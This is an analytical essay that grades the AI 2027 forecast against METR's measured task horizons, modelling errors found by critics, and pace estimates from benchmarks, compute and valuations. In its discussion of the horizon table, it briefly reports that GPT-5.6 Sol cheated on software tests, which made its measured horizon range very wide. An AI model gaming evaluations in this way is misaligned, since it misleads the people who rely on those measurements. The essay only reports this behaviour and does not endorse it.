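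The authors chose the central trajectory because it was fast. Growing the horizon from 15 minutes to 120 hours in 21 months takes 8.9 doublings, at an average of 2.4 months each. A constant doubling time that short would be just outside the forecasters' 80% interval. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, the first has to take just under 3.5 months instead of 4.5.

Otherwise, the missing speed has to come from AI-assisted research. With a first doubling of 4.5 months and the 10% reduction, AI progress would have to average 1.3 times its 2024 pace until the end of 2026. Lifland and Jurkovic attributed half of that progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. If computing power keeps growing at its 2024 rate, algorithms would have to improve on average about 1.6 times as fast as in 2024.

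In AI 2027, the uplift to research from AI reaches 1.9 at the end of 2026. If it rose evenly from 1.1, the model's starting value, it would average 1.5 over the period, and the horizon would reach about 80 hours instead of 16. A slightly shorter first doubling, of 4.3 months, would close the remaining gap. The forecasters' middle estimate for the doubling time is therefore almost fast enough for the scenario, but only if successive doublings get shorter and AI speeds up research as much as the scenario depicts.

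The AI Futures Project later built a new model and adjusted its settings by hand to match the story's pace. That version gives a horizon of about a year at the end of 2026. There are therefore several figures that a grader could call AI 2027's prediction:

| Basis | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Constant doubling time of 4.5 months | 6.4 hours |
| Each doubling takes 10% less time | 16 hours |
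| The same, with the story's research speed-up | About 80 hours |
| Central trajectory from the April 2025 model | About 120 hours |
| Hand-adjusted trajectory from the newer model | About a year (2,000 working hours) |

The 120-hour figure seems the fairest test of the scenario, because it comes from the model published with AI 2027 and matches the scenario's dates. The 16-hour figure is a better test of the superexponential assumption alone. An AI with a 16-hour horizon at the end of 2026 would fit that assumption well but still be almost three doublings short of 120 hours.

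### Why should doublings get faster?

In June 2025 a forum writer known as titotal published a long critique of the forecast, arguing that its curves had little theoretical or empirical support and that people should not base life decisions on them. Lifland and his colleagues replied in late 2025 with *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*. They admitted several mistakes, for which they had paid titotal $500, but defended most of the model.

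They pointed out that people can't avoid such decisions. Someone considering law school has to assume something about when AI will be able to do legal work, and a rough model is better than intuition alone. This is a fair defence of publishing a model, but it doesn't show that this one has the right shape.

One of titotal's objections was that the date on which the curve reaches an infinite horizon depends only on the first doubling time and how quickly later doubling times shrink. If the starting horizon were 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, the curve would still reach infinity in December 2028.

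Lifland replied that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling, since the difficulty of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is. Extending the curve downwards this way makes the first doubling from 15 nanoseconds take about 16 years, and the horizon takes more than 160 years to become infinite. This resolves the nanosecond example, but it gives no reason to expect each doubling to take 10% less time than the one before.

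Lifland's main reason for expecting horizon doublings to get faster is that an AI might become better than people at coding tasks of every length. A task's length is the time it takes a person, so there may be no length at which this AI's success rate falls below 80%, which would make its horizon infinite. A horizon that doubles at a constant rate never becomes infinite, so if AI can get this good after a finite amount of progress, doublings must get faster at some point.

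Even a brilliant programmer sometimes fails through bad luck, which complicates this argument. Lifland considered human coders who work a hundred times faster than normal and so could make a hundred attempts at a task in the time allowed for one. If each attempt had an independent 2% chance of success, at least one would succeed 87% of the time (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). As long as the coders could tell which attempt had worked, their success rate would stay above 80% even on such hard tasks.

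The second reason is that people use the same skills to manage a year-long project as a decade-long one. They divide it into smaller projects, notice mistakes and change their plans. The AI Futures Project therefore expected an AI to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks, though the two increases are similar in proportion.

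But its own explanation of why AI struggles with long tasks also suggests why doublings might take longer over time. AI companies can have a model practise predicting the next word billions of times, but playing a billion ten-hour video games would take ten billion hours. If a model has to practise on tasks of a certain length before it can do them, each doubling may require more training than the last. Lifland and Jurkovic mentioned this possibility in a footnote.

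These arguments make it plausible that doublings will eventually speed up, but they give little indication of when. Lifland's intuition was that the effect would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. When he estimated how hard different doublings should be, without first checking what his answers implied for the curve, he concluded that the curve was too aggressive at short horizons. Yet the model applies the 10% reduction from the first doubling, and the curve reaches only 16 hours by the end of 2026. His reasoning therefore gives little support for shrinking doubling times in the period that anyone can check so far. It matters much more for 2027 and later, and he now thinks that 45% was too low a probability for superexponential growth overall.

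Past data don't show which curve is right either. titotal showed that very different curves fit METR's results about equally well, and the authors agreed. For example, METR's data give GPT-3, released in mid-2020, an 80% horizon of about two seconds. Extended back from March 2025 without research speed-ups, the constant curve reaches two seconds in late 2021, about a year and a half too late, while the shrinking curve reaches it in mid-2019, about a year too early. The shrinking curve is a little closer, but the authors put little weight on such early models, which METR measured with a different kind of very short task.

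### The wrongly drawn curve

titotal also discovered that a graph the authors had been sharing did not come from their model. It appeared on AI 2027's website and showed horizons rising past METR's measurements towards a superhuman coder in March 2027. The authors had meant it as a simplified picture of the story, with each doubling 15% faster than the last, and had left out research speed-ups. Lifland had planned to replace it with a real trajectory from the model but ran out of time before publication.

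Well after the critique, the authors found that they had drawn even the simplified curve incorrectly. Their code made each doubling of the horizon's logarithm 15% easier, instead of each doubling of the horizon. An eight-second horizon is 2³ seconds. Doubling the horizon gives 16 seconds, but doubling its logarithm gives 2⁶, or 64 seconds, and doubling the logarithm again gives 2¹², or 68 minutes. Only a few doublings of the logarithm separate eight seconds from several years, so the curve bent much less than the authors intended.

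As a result, it was too high in 2025 but about right at the start of 2027. The graph also showed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon as 30 minutes instead of 15, an error the authors corrected in July 2025.

The graph mattered because the authors used it to judge new results. Alexander wrote that OpenAI's newest models had landed on the faster curve the group had predicted. Kokotajlo was more careful, saying that the results were consistent with the superexponential prediction but that it was much too early to settle the question. In their reply to titotal, the authors apologised for the error but argued that it had understated their case, since the forecasting model's real trajectories were lower in 2025 and new AI systems would have matched them more easily.

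They are right about the direction of the error. However, a few months of results could show at most that horizons were doubling quickly, not that the doublings were getting faster, as the authors also acknowledged. The choice of curve also greatly affected their later grading. At the start of 2026, the AI Futures Project put real progress at 1.04 times the pace of the central trajectory, but only 0.66 times the pace of the wrongly drawn curve.

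### The nine-month bug

Another error affected the forecast itself. At the start of the model, algorithms improve 1.1 times as fast as they would without AI. In Lifland's version, this multiplier reaches 8.5 when the superhuman coder arrives, and the program has to interpolate between the two values.

Lifland meant the program to use only the part of the speed-up that comes from AI, which is 0.1 at the start and 7.5 at the end. Halfway through, this part should be the geometric mean of the two, √(0.1 × 7.5) = 0.87, for a total speed-up of 1.87. The program instead took the geometric mean of the totals, √(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06. Since algorithms account for half of AI progress, the program made overall progress at the halfway point about twice as fast as in 2024, instead of about 1.4 times as fast.

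titotal exposed the problem by running the model backwards. With the faulty formula, the speed-up falls below 1 in the past. Going as far back from the start as the halfway point is forward gives about 0.4, which would mean that AI had once cut the speed of research by more than half. The intended formula gives 1.01, a negligible benefit, which is much more sensible for early language models.

Fixing this bug moved the model's median for the superhuman coder back by about nine months. Lifland's earlier changes in May 2025, many prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, had already moved the median from August 2027 to February 2029. The largest change shifted it by 13 months by taking better account of diminishing returns to research. Lifland also stopped assuming that superexponential growth either starts immediately or never starts, and made it more likely to start as horizons get longer.

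Together, the changes put the model's median for a superhuman coder at November 2029 and cut the probability of one by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Lifland's overall forecast, which allowed for factors outside the model, had been more cautious from the beginning, and its published median of 2030 was already close to the corrected result.

In December 2025 the authors added a disclaimer to the original forecast, saying that it "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". This is a fair description of the setting that most affects the curve's shape, since the 10% reduction is a guess and the original model included no uncertainty about it.

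### Later doubling times

On 31 December 2025 the AI Futures Project released a replacement, the AI Futures Model. Its main coding milestone is the automated coder, an AI that a company would choose to keep over all its human software engineers. Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed a horizon doubling time of 5.5 months, longer than the original 4.5 months.

The new model still makes each doubling easier than the last, but the median reduction is 8% instead of 10%. With a first doubling of 5.5 months, the horizon would become infinite after about 69 months instead of 45, again leaving out research speed-ups. As in the original model, the reduction applies to effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods, and not directly to calendar time. If companies increase their computing power more slowly, doublings can take longer even though each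 requires less progress.

Three months later, in the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo and Lifland shortened their doubling time estimates again, to 4 and 4.5 months. They said this was because METR's new task suite showed faster growth than the old one, newly tested models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, and they had looked more closely at the existing results. Kokotajlo also cut his estimate of the 80% horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. His median forecast for the automated coder's arrival moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030.

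Lifland was back at the doubling time he had used a year earlier, and his overall median was still around 2030. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's blog post about the update, he worked out why his forecast was later than Kokotajlo's. Changing Kokotajlo's doubling time from 4 months to 4.5 moved the predicted arrival of the automated coder from June 2028 to October 2028. Also changing the required horizon from one year to Lifland's 125 years delayed it by another 14 months, to December 2029.

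The second change adds seven doublings, which take only about two months each in the model. At a constant doubling time of 4.5 months, they would take more than two and a half years. The disagreement over what an automated coder needs would matter much more if doublings didn't get faster.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026) reported that the group's timelines had become slightly shorter and that the group was somewhat more confident in them. The group no longer relied on METR's horizons alone to predict when the automated coder would arrive.

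## How fast did measured horizons grow?

The best public model's 80% horizon rose from 15 minutes in February 2025 to about three hours in April 2026, doubling every 3.7 months. Lifland and Jurkovic had assumed 4.5 months, so growth looks slightly faster than forecast. But METR changed its task suite between those dates, and adjusting for that change could raise the doubling time to nearly five months. At either rate, horizons would not reach the 120 hours (three working weeks) that AI 2027's scenario requires by the end of 2026.

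### The measured values

The table lists each suite's results separately. The TH1.1 values include METR's March 2026 correction, except for the interval for Claude Opus 4.5. Most of the TH1.0 values at 80% come from tdo (2025), *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that tracked METR's results. The last row comes from Faisal (2026), *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news article that relays The Information's account of METR's November update.

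| Suite | Model | Released | 50% horizon (interval) | 80% horizon (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TH1.0 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 56 minutes (28–94) | 15 minutes |
| TH1.0 | o3 | April 2025 | 94 minutes (48–165) | 20 minutes |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5 | August 2025 | 138 minutes (68–281) | 25 minutes |
| TH1.0 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 173 minutes (81–411) | – |
| TH1.0 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.8 hours (1.8–21) | 27 minutes |
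| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.8–12) | 49 minutes |
| TH1.1 | Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5–66) | 70 minutes |
| TH1.1 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 90 minutes |
| TH1.1 | Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | 17.4 hours (8.5–55) | 3.1 hours (1.6–6.7) |
| TH1.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours | – |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | About a work week | – |

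GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon range reflects the three ways of scoring its cheating, so it adds almost no evidence about the trend. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, METR didn't think the model was far above the best existing ones.

The list also has gaps, and in the summer of 2026 it still had no horizons for Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5. METR warns readers not to treat its results as a complete record of the strongest models. It tests what it has time for and gives priority to models that might pose risks by acting autonomously.

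### Why the doubling time depends on the window

A doubling time comes from fitting a line through the horizons of models released in some period, so it depends on the period's start and end dates. METR's figures range from 89 to 196 days. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) calculated separate doubling times for 2024 and for 2025 up to August.

| Models or date of estimate | Suite | Doubling time | Growth in a year | Source |
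|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | TH1.0 | 196 days | 3.6 times | METR |
| Since 2023 | TH1.0 | 165 days | 4.6 times | METR |
| Since 2023 | TH1.1 | 131 days | 6.9 times | METR |
| Since 2024 | TH1.0 | 109 days | 10 times | METR |
| Since 2024 | TH1.1 | 89 days | 17 times | METR |
| 2024 only | TH1.0 | About 185 days | 3.9 times | Greenblatt |
| January to August 2025 | TH1.0 | About 135 days | 6.5 times | Greenblatt |
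| Estimate of May 2026 | 80% horizons | 4.2 months | 7 times | AISI |
| Estimate of June 2026 | – | About 4 months | 8 times | Anthropic |
| Estimate of November 2026 | November 2026 | 3.6 months | 10 times | Faisal |

The measured doubling time depends on the starting point because horizons barely grew in the six months before GPT-4o. On TH1.0, the November 2023 version of GPT-4 had a 50% horizon of 8.5 minutes, and GPT-4o had one of 9.2 minutes. Horizons doubled every 147 days from that version of GPT-4 to Opus 4.5, but every 113 days from GPT-4o to Opus 4.5. The shorter doubling time is close to METR's figure for models since 2024, which also leaves out most of the slow period.

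A single strong model at the end of the period can change the estimated doubling time even more. OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on 19 November 2025, and its horizon on TH1.0 was 1.8 times o3's. That implied a doubling time of 247 days from o3's release in April, slower than the trend since 2019. Anthropic released Opus 4.5 five days later, and the doubling time from o3 to Opus 4.5 is 137 days. METR didn't publish Opus 4.5's result until 19 December, so for a month its data seemed to show a marked slowdown.

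Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had 2.4 times the horizon of Opus 4.5, which came out ten weeks earlier. That would mean a doubling every 57 days. However, the low end of Opus 4.6's interval is five hours, almost the same as Opus 4.5's estimate, so the data barely rule out zero growth between the two. For this reason, Lee warned in April that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artifact. The results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra make that less likely, since both stayed well above the old seven-month trend.

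The 89-day doubling time is the least reliable of METR's own estimates. It covers the shortest period, METR gave no uncertainty interval for it, and changing the task suite alone had lowered it from 109 days. The later estimates of around four months probably describe growth since 2024 better.

### The 80% horizon against the assumed curves

Lifland and Jurkovic's curves start from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon is 3 hours and 6 minutes, which is 12.4 times as long, or 3.6 doublings. The two models came out a little over 13 months apart, so the horizon doubled every 3.7 months on average. The ends of Mythos Preview's interval, 1.6 and 6.7 hours, give doubling times of 5.0 and 2.8 months.

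Some of this growth may come from the change of suite, though, since Opus 4.5's 80% horizon is nearly twice as long on TH1.1 as on TH1.0. Measuring growth up to Opus 4.5 on TH1.0 (15 to 27 minutes) and after it on TH1.1 (49 to 186 minutes) excludes this jump and gives 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.8 months. This may overcorrect, because Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 50% horizon was only 7% longer on TH1.1 than on TH1.0. If its 80% horizon also barely changed, a doubling time of 3.7 months is about right.

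For April 2026, the assumed curves give a horizon of 1.6 hours if doubling times lengthen, 1.9 if they stay constant and 2.4 if they shrink. Mythos Preview's measured horizon of 3.1 hours is above all three, but after the correction it is equivalent to about 1.7 hours on TH1.0, between the two slowest curves. METR's results therefore support the general speed that Lifland and Jurkovic assumed, but because the fit depends on the correction, they can't show whether doublings were getting faster.

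Growth was also uneven. On TH1.0, the 80% horizon rose from 15 to 27 minutes over nine months of 2025, a doubling time of more than ten months. On TH1.1, it then rose from 49 minutes to 3.1 hours in less than five months, doubling every 2.3 months. Most of the second increase comes from one model whose estimate has a wide interval, so the speedup is only weak evidence of superexponential growth.

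In August 2025 the slow part of this growth looked like a clear failure for AI 2027, because the scenario's graph was wrongly drawn and much too high in 2025. When tdo posted GPT-5's 80% horizon of 25 minutes, another user replied that the graph showed four hours at the end of the year and called the result strong evidence against the superexponential model.

The same confusion explains why the AI Futures Project reported two pace multipliers for horizons in early 2026, 1.04 and 0.66. Both use the same METR results, adjusted for the new suite, but the first compares them with the central trajectory and the second with the wrongly drawn curve. If ten months had passed since the start, AI would have reached the horizon that the central trajectory reaches after 10.4 months and the wrongly drawn curve reaches after 6.6 months. The group also estimated that using its newer model in April 2025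 would have given a result somewhere between the two.

The 1.04 figure is fairer because the central trajectory came from the actual forecasting model. But keeping up with that trajectory in 2025 was relatively easy. If a curve starts at 15 minutes, each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and the horizon reaches 120 hours on schedule, only about three of the nine doublings happen before the end of 2025, and the other six have to happen in 2026.

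### Can anyone check the 120 hours?

The 80% horizon would have to grow from 3.1 hours at Mythos Preview's release in April 2026 to 120 hours by the end of December. That is 5.3 doublings in less than nine months, or one every 1.7 months. Even starting from 6.7 hours, the top of Mythos Preview's interval, it would have to double every 2.1 months. METR has not measured growth that fast over any period long enough to give a reliable estimate.

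If the horizon instead keeps doubling every 3.7 months, it will be about 16 hours at the end of 2026 and reach 120 hours in late 2027. Lifland and Jurkovic's shrinking doubling time, which starts at 4.5 months, also gives 16 hours for the end of 2026. A measurement of 16 hours then would support the forecasters' estimate of how fast horizons grow, but it couldn't show that growth was superexponential.

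TH1.1 can't test the 120-hour figure because its longest tasks take people about 30 hours. The suite that Kinniment and colleagues introduced in November 2026 contains much longer tasks. Jurkovic, who co-wrote the original forecast, contributed to it. The work-week horizon reported for GPT-6 Astra is presumably its 50% horizon, METR's usual headline figure. Mythos Preview's 50% horizon was 5.6 times its 80% horizon. If the same ratio holds for Astra, its 80% horizon is roughly seven hours.

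A different method gives a similar answer. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a November 2026 critique of fast forecasts, Naam describes a rule of thumb that the 80% horizon doubles with about every five points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. His comparisons imply 80% horizons of about nine hours for OpenAI's models and six for Google's. Benjamin Todd, the founder of 80,000 Hours, estimated from Anthropic's version of the index that the best available models could do tasks of 30 to 40 hours. That fits METR's figure of a work week if he meant a 50% horizon.

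The curves that reach 120 hours on time pass through roughly 30 hours in early September, when OpenAI released Astra. The estimate of seven hours is about two doublings short of that. Even if Astra's 80% horizon were the work week, it would be only a third of the required 120 hours, with four months left. METR's November results therefore come close to refuting the 120-hour figure for public models, although the seven-hour estimate is rough.

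A pass would be much harder to establish than a miss. METR publishes a model's horizon only once the model is public, and testing typically takes at least one to two weeks, so a model released in late December would probably have no result by the end of the year. Companies also have stronger models that outsiders can't use. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* lists three unreleased Anthropic models that finished training between July and October 2026. One of them could have a far longer horizon than Astra, but no published measurement would show it.

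In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, forecast the best 50% horizon at the end of the year, giving a median of 24 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. As she explained in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she had already allowed for some acceleration; the old trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours a few weeks after her forecast. Her dataset had 19 software tasks of more than eight hours, and Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With ten months still to go, Cotra no longer found it very plausible that AI would fail half of all 24-hour tasks in December.

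She raised her forecast to more than 100 hours, according to the website AI Productivity, but warned that task horizons start to break down as a concept at that length. Astra's horizon of one work week is well above her January median but less than half her revised figure. A 100-hour horizon at 50% success would still fall short of AI 2027's figure, which is 120 hours at the stricter standard of 80% success.

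### Will the faster growth last?

Horizons can keep doubling every four months or so without the doubling time getting shorter. When METR compared curves for models released from 2019 to March 2025, an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. A hyperbola, like AI 2027's shrinking doubling times, reaches infinity at a finite date. METR also rejected an S-shaped curve because it had seen no evidence of a slowdown. The 3.6-month doubling time reported in November suggests that the exponential has continued. It shows no further acceleration, since METR's January estimate for models since 2024 was already shorter, at 89 days (2.9 months).

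The best evidence that progress will accelerate further comes from inside Anthropic, where METR spent 11 weeks studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. The Indian Express reports that METR found scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and saw no significant bottlenecks ahead. If each model helps build the next one sooner, doubling times should keep falling. AI 2027 relied on this research speed-up for its later months.

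Outsiders can't check most of that reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that someone looking only at public models could see one jump at Mythos Preview and otherwise no change in the growth rate. The trend is clearly steeper only when unreleased models are included.

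Naam adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, so its progress sped up more than progress in the industry's best models did. He also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs seems to explain much of the acceleration. Their analysis doesn't establish how much of it came from AI's help. If they are right, rapid progress depends on companies continuing to increase those inputs quickly. The AI Futures Project itself expects growth in training compute and human labour to slow, which would slow progress unless AI's help makes up for it.

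Progress may also slow as reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns from whether it succeeded, becomes harder to scale up. Newsroom America notes that this training has driven gains in coding and maths, where a program can check the answers. A company could multiply the computing power it used for this training many times over while that was a small share of its total, but once the share is large, further growth has to come from buying more chips. The philosopher Toby Ord makes a similar argument about the computing power models use while answering, and expects noticeably slower progress from 2027.

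This argument is plausible, but its predictions about timing have been poor so far. Greenblatt had seen a reasonable case that reinforcement learning would produce an eight-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached only a little over two hours, and he concluded that progress was only somewhat faster than the historical rate. Opus 4.6 passed eight hours six months later, so the lack of a large jump by August 2025 was a poor guide to the months that followed.

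Results on real work give some support to both sides. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often the company's agents completed its own research tasks without help. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Naam argues from OpenAI's data that the 80% horizon on such tasks grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies.

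Applying METR's formula to just those two groups of tasks gives a 50% horizon that rose from about 50 minutes in March to 2.2 hours in October, doubling every five months. The 80% horizon rose only from about 13 to 16 minutes. OpenAI's agents improved more on long tasks than on shorter ones, which flattened the curve of success rate against task length and raised the 50% horizon much more than the 80% one. The fit uses only two points, and the 80% figures lie well outside them, so it can't give a precise growth rate. But it suggests that 50% horizons on real research tasks were also growing faster than the old seven-month doubling trend, while the 80% horizons that AI 2027's forecast used were growing much more slowly.

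By September 2027 the competing predictions should be far enough apart to test. Starting from Astra's 50% horizon of one work week, the 2019 to 2025 trend would give a horizon of nearly four work weeks, while a doubling time of 3.6 months would give about ten. If AI-assisted research is shortening the doubling time, as METR's findings at Anthropic suggest, the horizon should be even longer, though METR will need enough tasks of that length to measure it.

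## How far behind or ahead of the scenario do these results put reality?

AI has progressed somewhat more slowly than AI 2027 depicted. The AI Futures Project put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's speed in February 2026 and at 70% to 90% in August. These estimates rely little on test scores, which would be an unreliable basis because SWE-bench Verified alone gives a speed anywhere from 16% to 94%, depending on the method. Other forecasters also overestimated progress on that test in 2025, while underestimating progress elsewhere, so AI 2027's overestimate is only weak evidence against that scenario in particular.

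### Working out the pace on one test

The pace multiplier is the speed of real progress divided by the speed the scenario depicts. If AI takes two years to make the progress that the scenario fits into one, the multiplier is 0.5, or 50%.

One way to calculate it for a benchmark is to compare gains up to a fixed date. AI 2027 predicted 85% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of August 2025, and the AI Futures Project graded this against Claude Opus 4.1's 74.5%. From the group's starting score of 72%, AI made 2.5 of the 13 points predicted, which is 19%. Other starting scores give very different results:

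| Starting score in April 2025 | Score at the end of August | Gain made, out of gain predicted | Pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% (AI Futures Project) | 74.5% | 2.5 of 13 points | 19% |
| 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts) | 74.5% | 4.2 of 14.7 | 29% |
| 65% (top of the public leaderboard) | 74.5% | 9.5 of 20 | 48% |
| 62.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one attempt) | 74.5% | 12.2 of 22.7 | 54% |
| 70.3% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet, several attempts) | 80.2% (Claude Sonnet 4, several attempts) | 9.9 of 14.7 | 67% |

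The 29% figure is an unfair test of the forecast because it compares a score from several attempts with a score from a single attempt. Allowing several attempts on both dates gives 67%. The AI Futures Project picked the starting score that makes its own forecast look worst. The multiplier is sensitive to the starting score because the predicted gain was small. Lowering the starting score by seven points adds seven points to both the predicted gain and the real gain, which was only 2.5 points.

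Another way to measure the pace is to divide the time the scenario allowed for reaching a fixed score by the time AI took to reach it. The deadline was 150 days after AI 2027 came out, and Anthropic reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview after 369 days, so progress ran at 150/369, or 41%, of the scenario's pace. If Blitzy's 9 September claim of 86.8% counts, the figure is 150/159, or 94%.

This method doesn't need a starting score. It gives a higher figure than 19% because progress was uneven. At a steady 19% of the predicted speed, AI would not have reached 85% until May 2027, but scores jumped in November 2025 and again in April 2026. The date when AI reached 85% reflects both jumps, while the comparison of gains stops in August 2025.

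The 41% figure also doesn't account for how far Mythos Preview exceeded the threshold. The predicted straight line from 72% to 85%, if extended, reaches Mythos Preview's 93.9% after about 253 days, so the pace on 7 April 2026 was 253/369, or 68%. That one launch more than doubled the pace, because a day earlier the best score was still Claude Opus 4.5's 80.9%, which the line reaches after 103 days, for a pace of 28%.

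### Why percentages mislead near the top

That straight line also reaches 100% in February 2026, and scores can't go any higher. Scores normally flatten as they approach the top, even when agents keep improving at the same rate. Suppose an agent improves enough to double its odds of solving each problem. A score of 50% would rise to 67%, 72% to 84%, 85% to 92%, and 94% to only 97%, so the same improvement adds 17 points in the middle of the scale and three near the top.

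A grader can allow for this by measuring progress in log odds, the scale METR uses in its horizon formula, which gives more weight to gains near 100%. The pace up to August 2025 then drops slightly, from 19% to 16%, because the predicted 13-point rise to 85% included higher scores, where each point counts for more. But the pace up to April 2026 rises from 68% to 92%, because the last few points before 93.9% count for much more.

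The 92% is probably too high. Many of the problems that agents failed in 2025 were faulty, and Mythos Preview may have remembered the answers to some of them, so the last few points of its score are poor evidence of skill. AI passed 85% on the same date on either scale, so 41% is the least arbitrary of these figures, though it still depends on the launch date of a single model.

Reality looks less far behind the scenario when measured by the dates on which AI systems reached AI 2027's other forecast scores. According to *Checking in on AI-2027*, a system beat the August forecast for OSWorld on 3 October 2025, which makes the pace 82%, or 64% if only single models count. On Cybench, models passed 85% in February 2026, roughly on schedule. The three tests average about 70%, but three are too few for a meaningful average, and RE-Bench is missing because nobody has published a score above the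 threshold.

### The AI Futures Project's own figures

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project reported that progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's speed, a rounded figure based on several averaging methods that gave between 58% and 66%. In AI 2027, the takeoff from fully automated coding to superintelligence lasts from the start to the end of 2027, or from about 21 to 33 months after the scenario was published. At 65% of the speed, it would last from about 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The group expected growth in computing power and in the number of researchers to slow, and its model, adjusted for this, has the takeoff running from mid-2028 to mid-2030.

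In July the group added a note raising the estimate to about 75%. In August the AI Futures Project gave a range of 70% to 90%, depending on which measures it included and how it averaged them. It calculated that a steady 75% would produce an automated coder in mid-2027, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would produce one in early 2028. Both dates imply that the scenario reaches this milestone around the end of 2026, a little before the more demanding superhuman coder. On that basis, 70% to 90% corresponds to dates between roughly February and September 2027.

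The rise from 65% doesn't show that AI sped up by the same amount, because the group had changed what it was grading. In August it dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025 and the computing predictions for late 2025. Leaving out old predictions is reasonable for describing the current pace, but it also removed the poor result on SWE-bench Verified. The group also stopped grading the leading Chinese company's computing power because it lacked data.

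Kokotajlo was struck that the pace estimate agreed with three other ways of predicting the automated coder, which extrapolate task horizons, coding uplift and company revenue. This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because horizons, uplift and revenue are also among the things the group grades to get the pace, and the same few people choose the settings for all four methods. Kokotajlo gave the pace estimate little weight, and it moved his forecast for the automated coder forward by one month.

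All of these dates assume that reality follows the scenario's path at a constant fraction of its speed. This is a reasonable way to correct a forecast that is slightly off. But progress in AI 2027 speeds up sharply in 2027, when AI takes over research, and results from 2025 and 2026 can't show whether that part of the scenario is right.

### What goes into the average

Benchmarks have little influence on the pace estimates. Of the 15 predictions that the AI Futures Project graded in February, seven concerned computing power, such as the size of the largest training run, and others concerned revenue, company valuations and uplift. If the group had taken a simple average of the 15 results, using 48% instead of 19% for SWE-bench Verified would have raised it by about two percentage points.

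A simple average of the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The group preferred to average within each category and then across categories, so that computing power wouldn't dominate. This made the forecast look worse, because growth in computing power was mostly on schedule. If all seven predictions about computing power had scored exactly 100%, the other eight would have averaged only 53%. The group's choice seems right, since its main uncertainty is how capable AI becomes with a given amount of computing power, not how much of it companies will buy.

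Uplift had by far the lowest score, at 17%. The blog Second Thoughts argued that this was the most important part of the forecast, because AI 2027 depends on AI speeding up its own development, and that the headline figure mostly reflected less relevant things such as benchmarks and data centres. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied in the comments that the low score came mainly from a change in where they thought uplift had started. To use invented numbers, suppose the scenario has uplift rising from 1.2 to 1.5 in a year, and the forecasters later decide that it really rose from 1.0 to 1.25. The real increase is 0.25 out of a predicted 0.3, or 83%. But measured from the original starting value of 1.2, it is only 0.05 out of 0.3, or 17%.

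The AI Futures Project (2026) told a reader that this arguably grades the forecast too harshly. That is fair for the rate of growth, but it does less to support the scenario's dates, because the speedup in research depends on the actual level of uplift. The group now believes that AI was about as helpful in late 2025 as it had once thought AI was at the start of that year. No one can observe uplift directly, so both the forecast and the grade are educated guesses.

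Company valuations show how quickly a grade can change. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when AI 2027 came out, and the scenario has the leading company reach $500 billion in June 2025. OpenAI reached that value in October. The group scored valuation at 44% in February, but a few months later Lifland said it looked about on trend, with private markets valuing the leading companies at around a trillion dollars. A valuation changes mainly when investors strike a new deal, and the best benchmark score changes only when a company launches a new model, so either can look badly late one month and nearly on time the next.

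In August the group's biggest error was in predicting public concern about AI, which had hardly risen in the poll the group used. Public concern doesn't affect how quickly AI improves, so this error is relevant to the scenario's description of society but not to whether its dates are right. Including it makes AI progress look slower than it is.

### How other forecasters did in 2025

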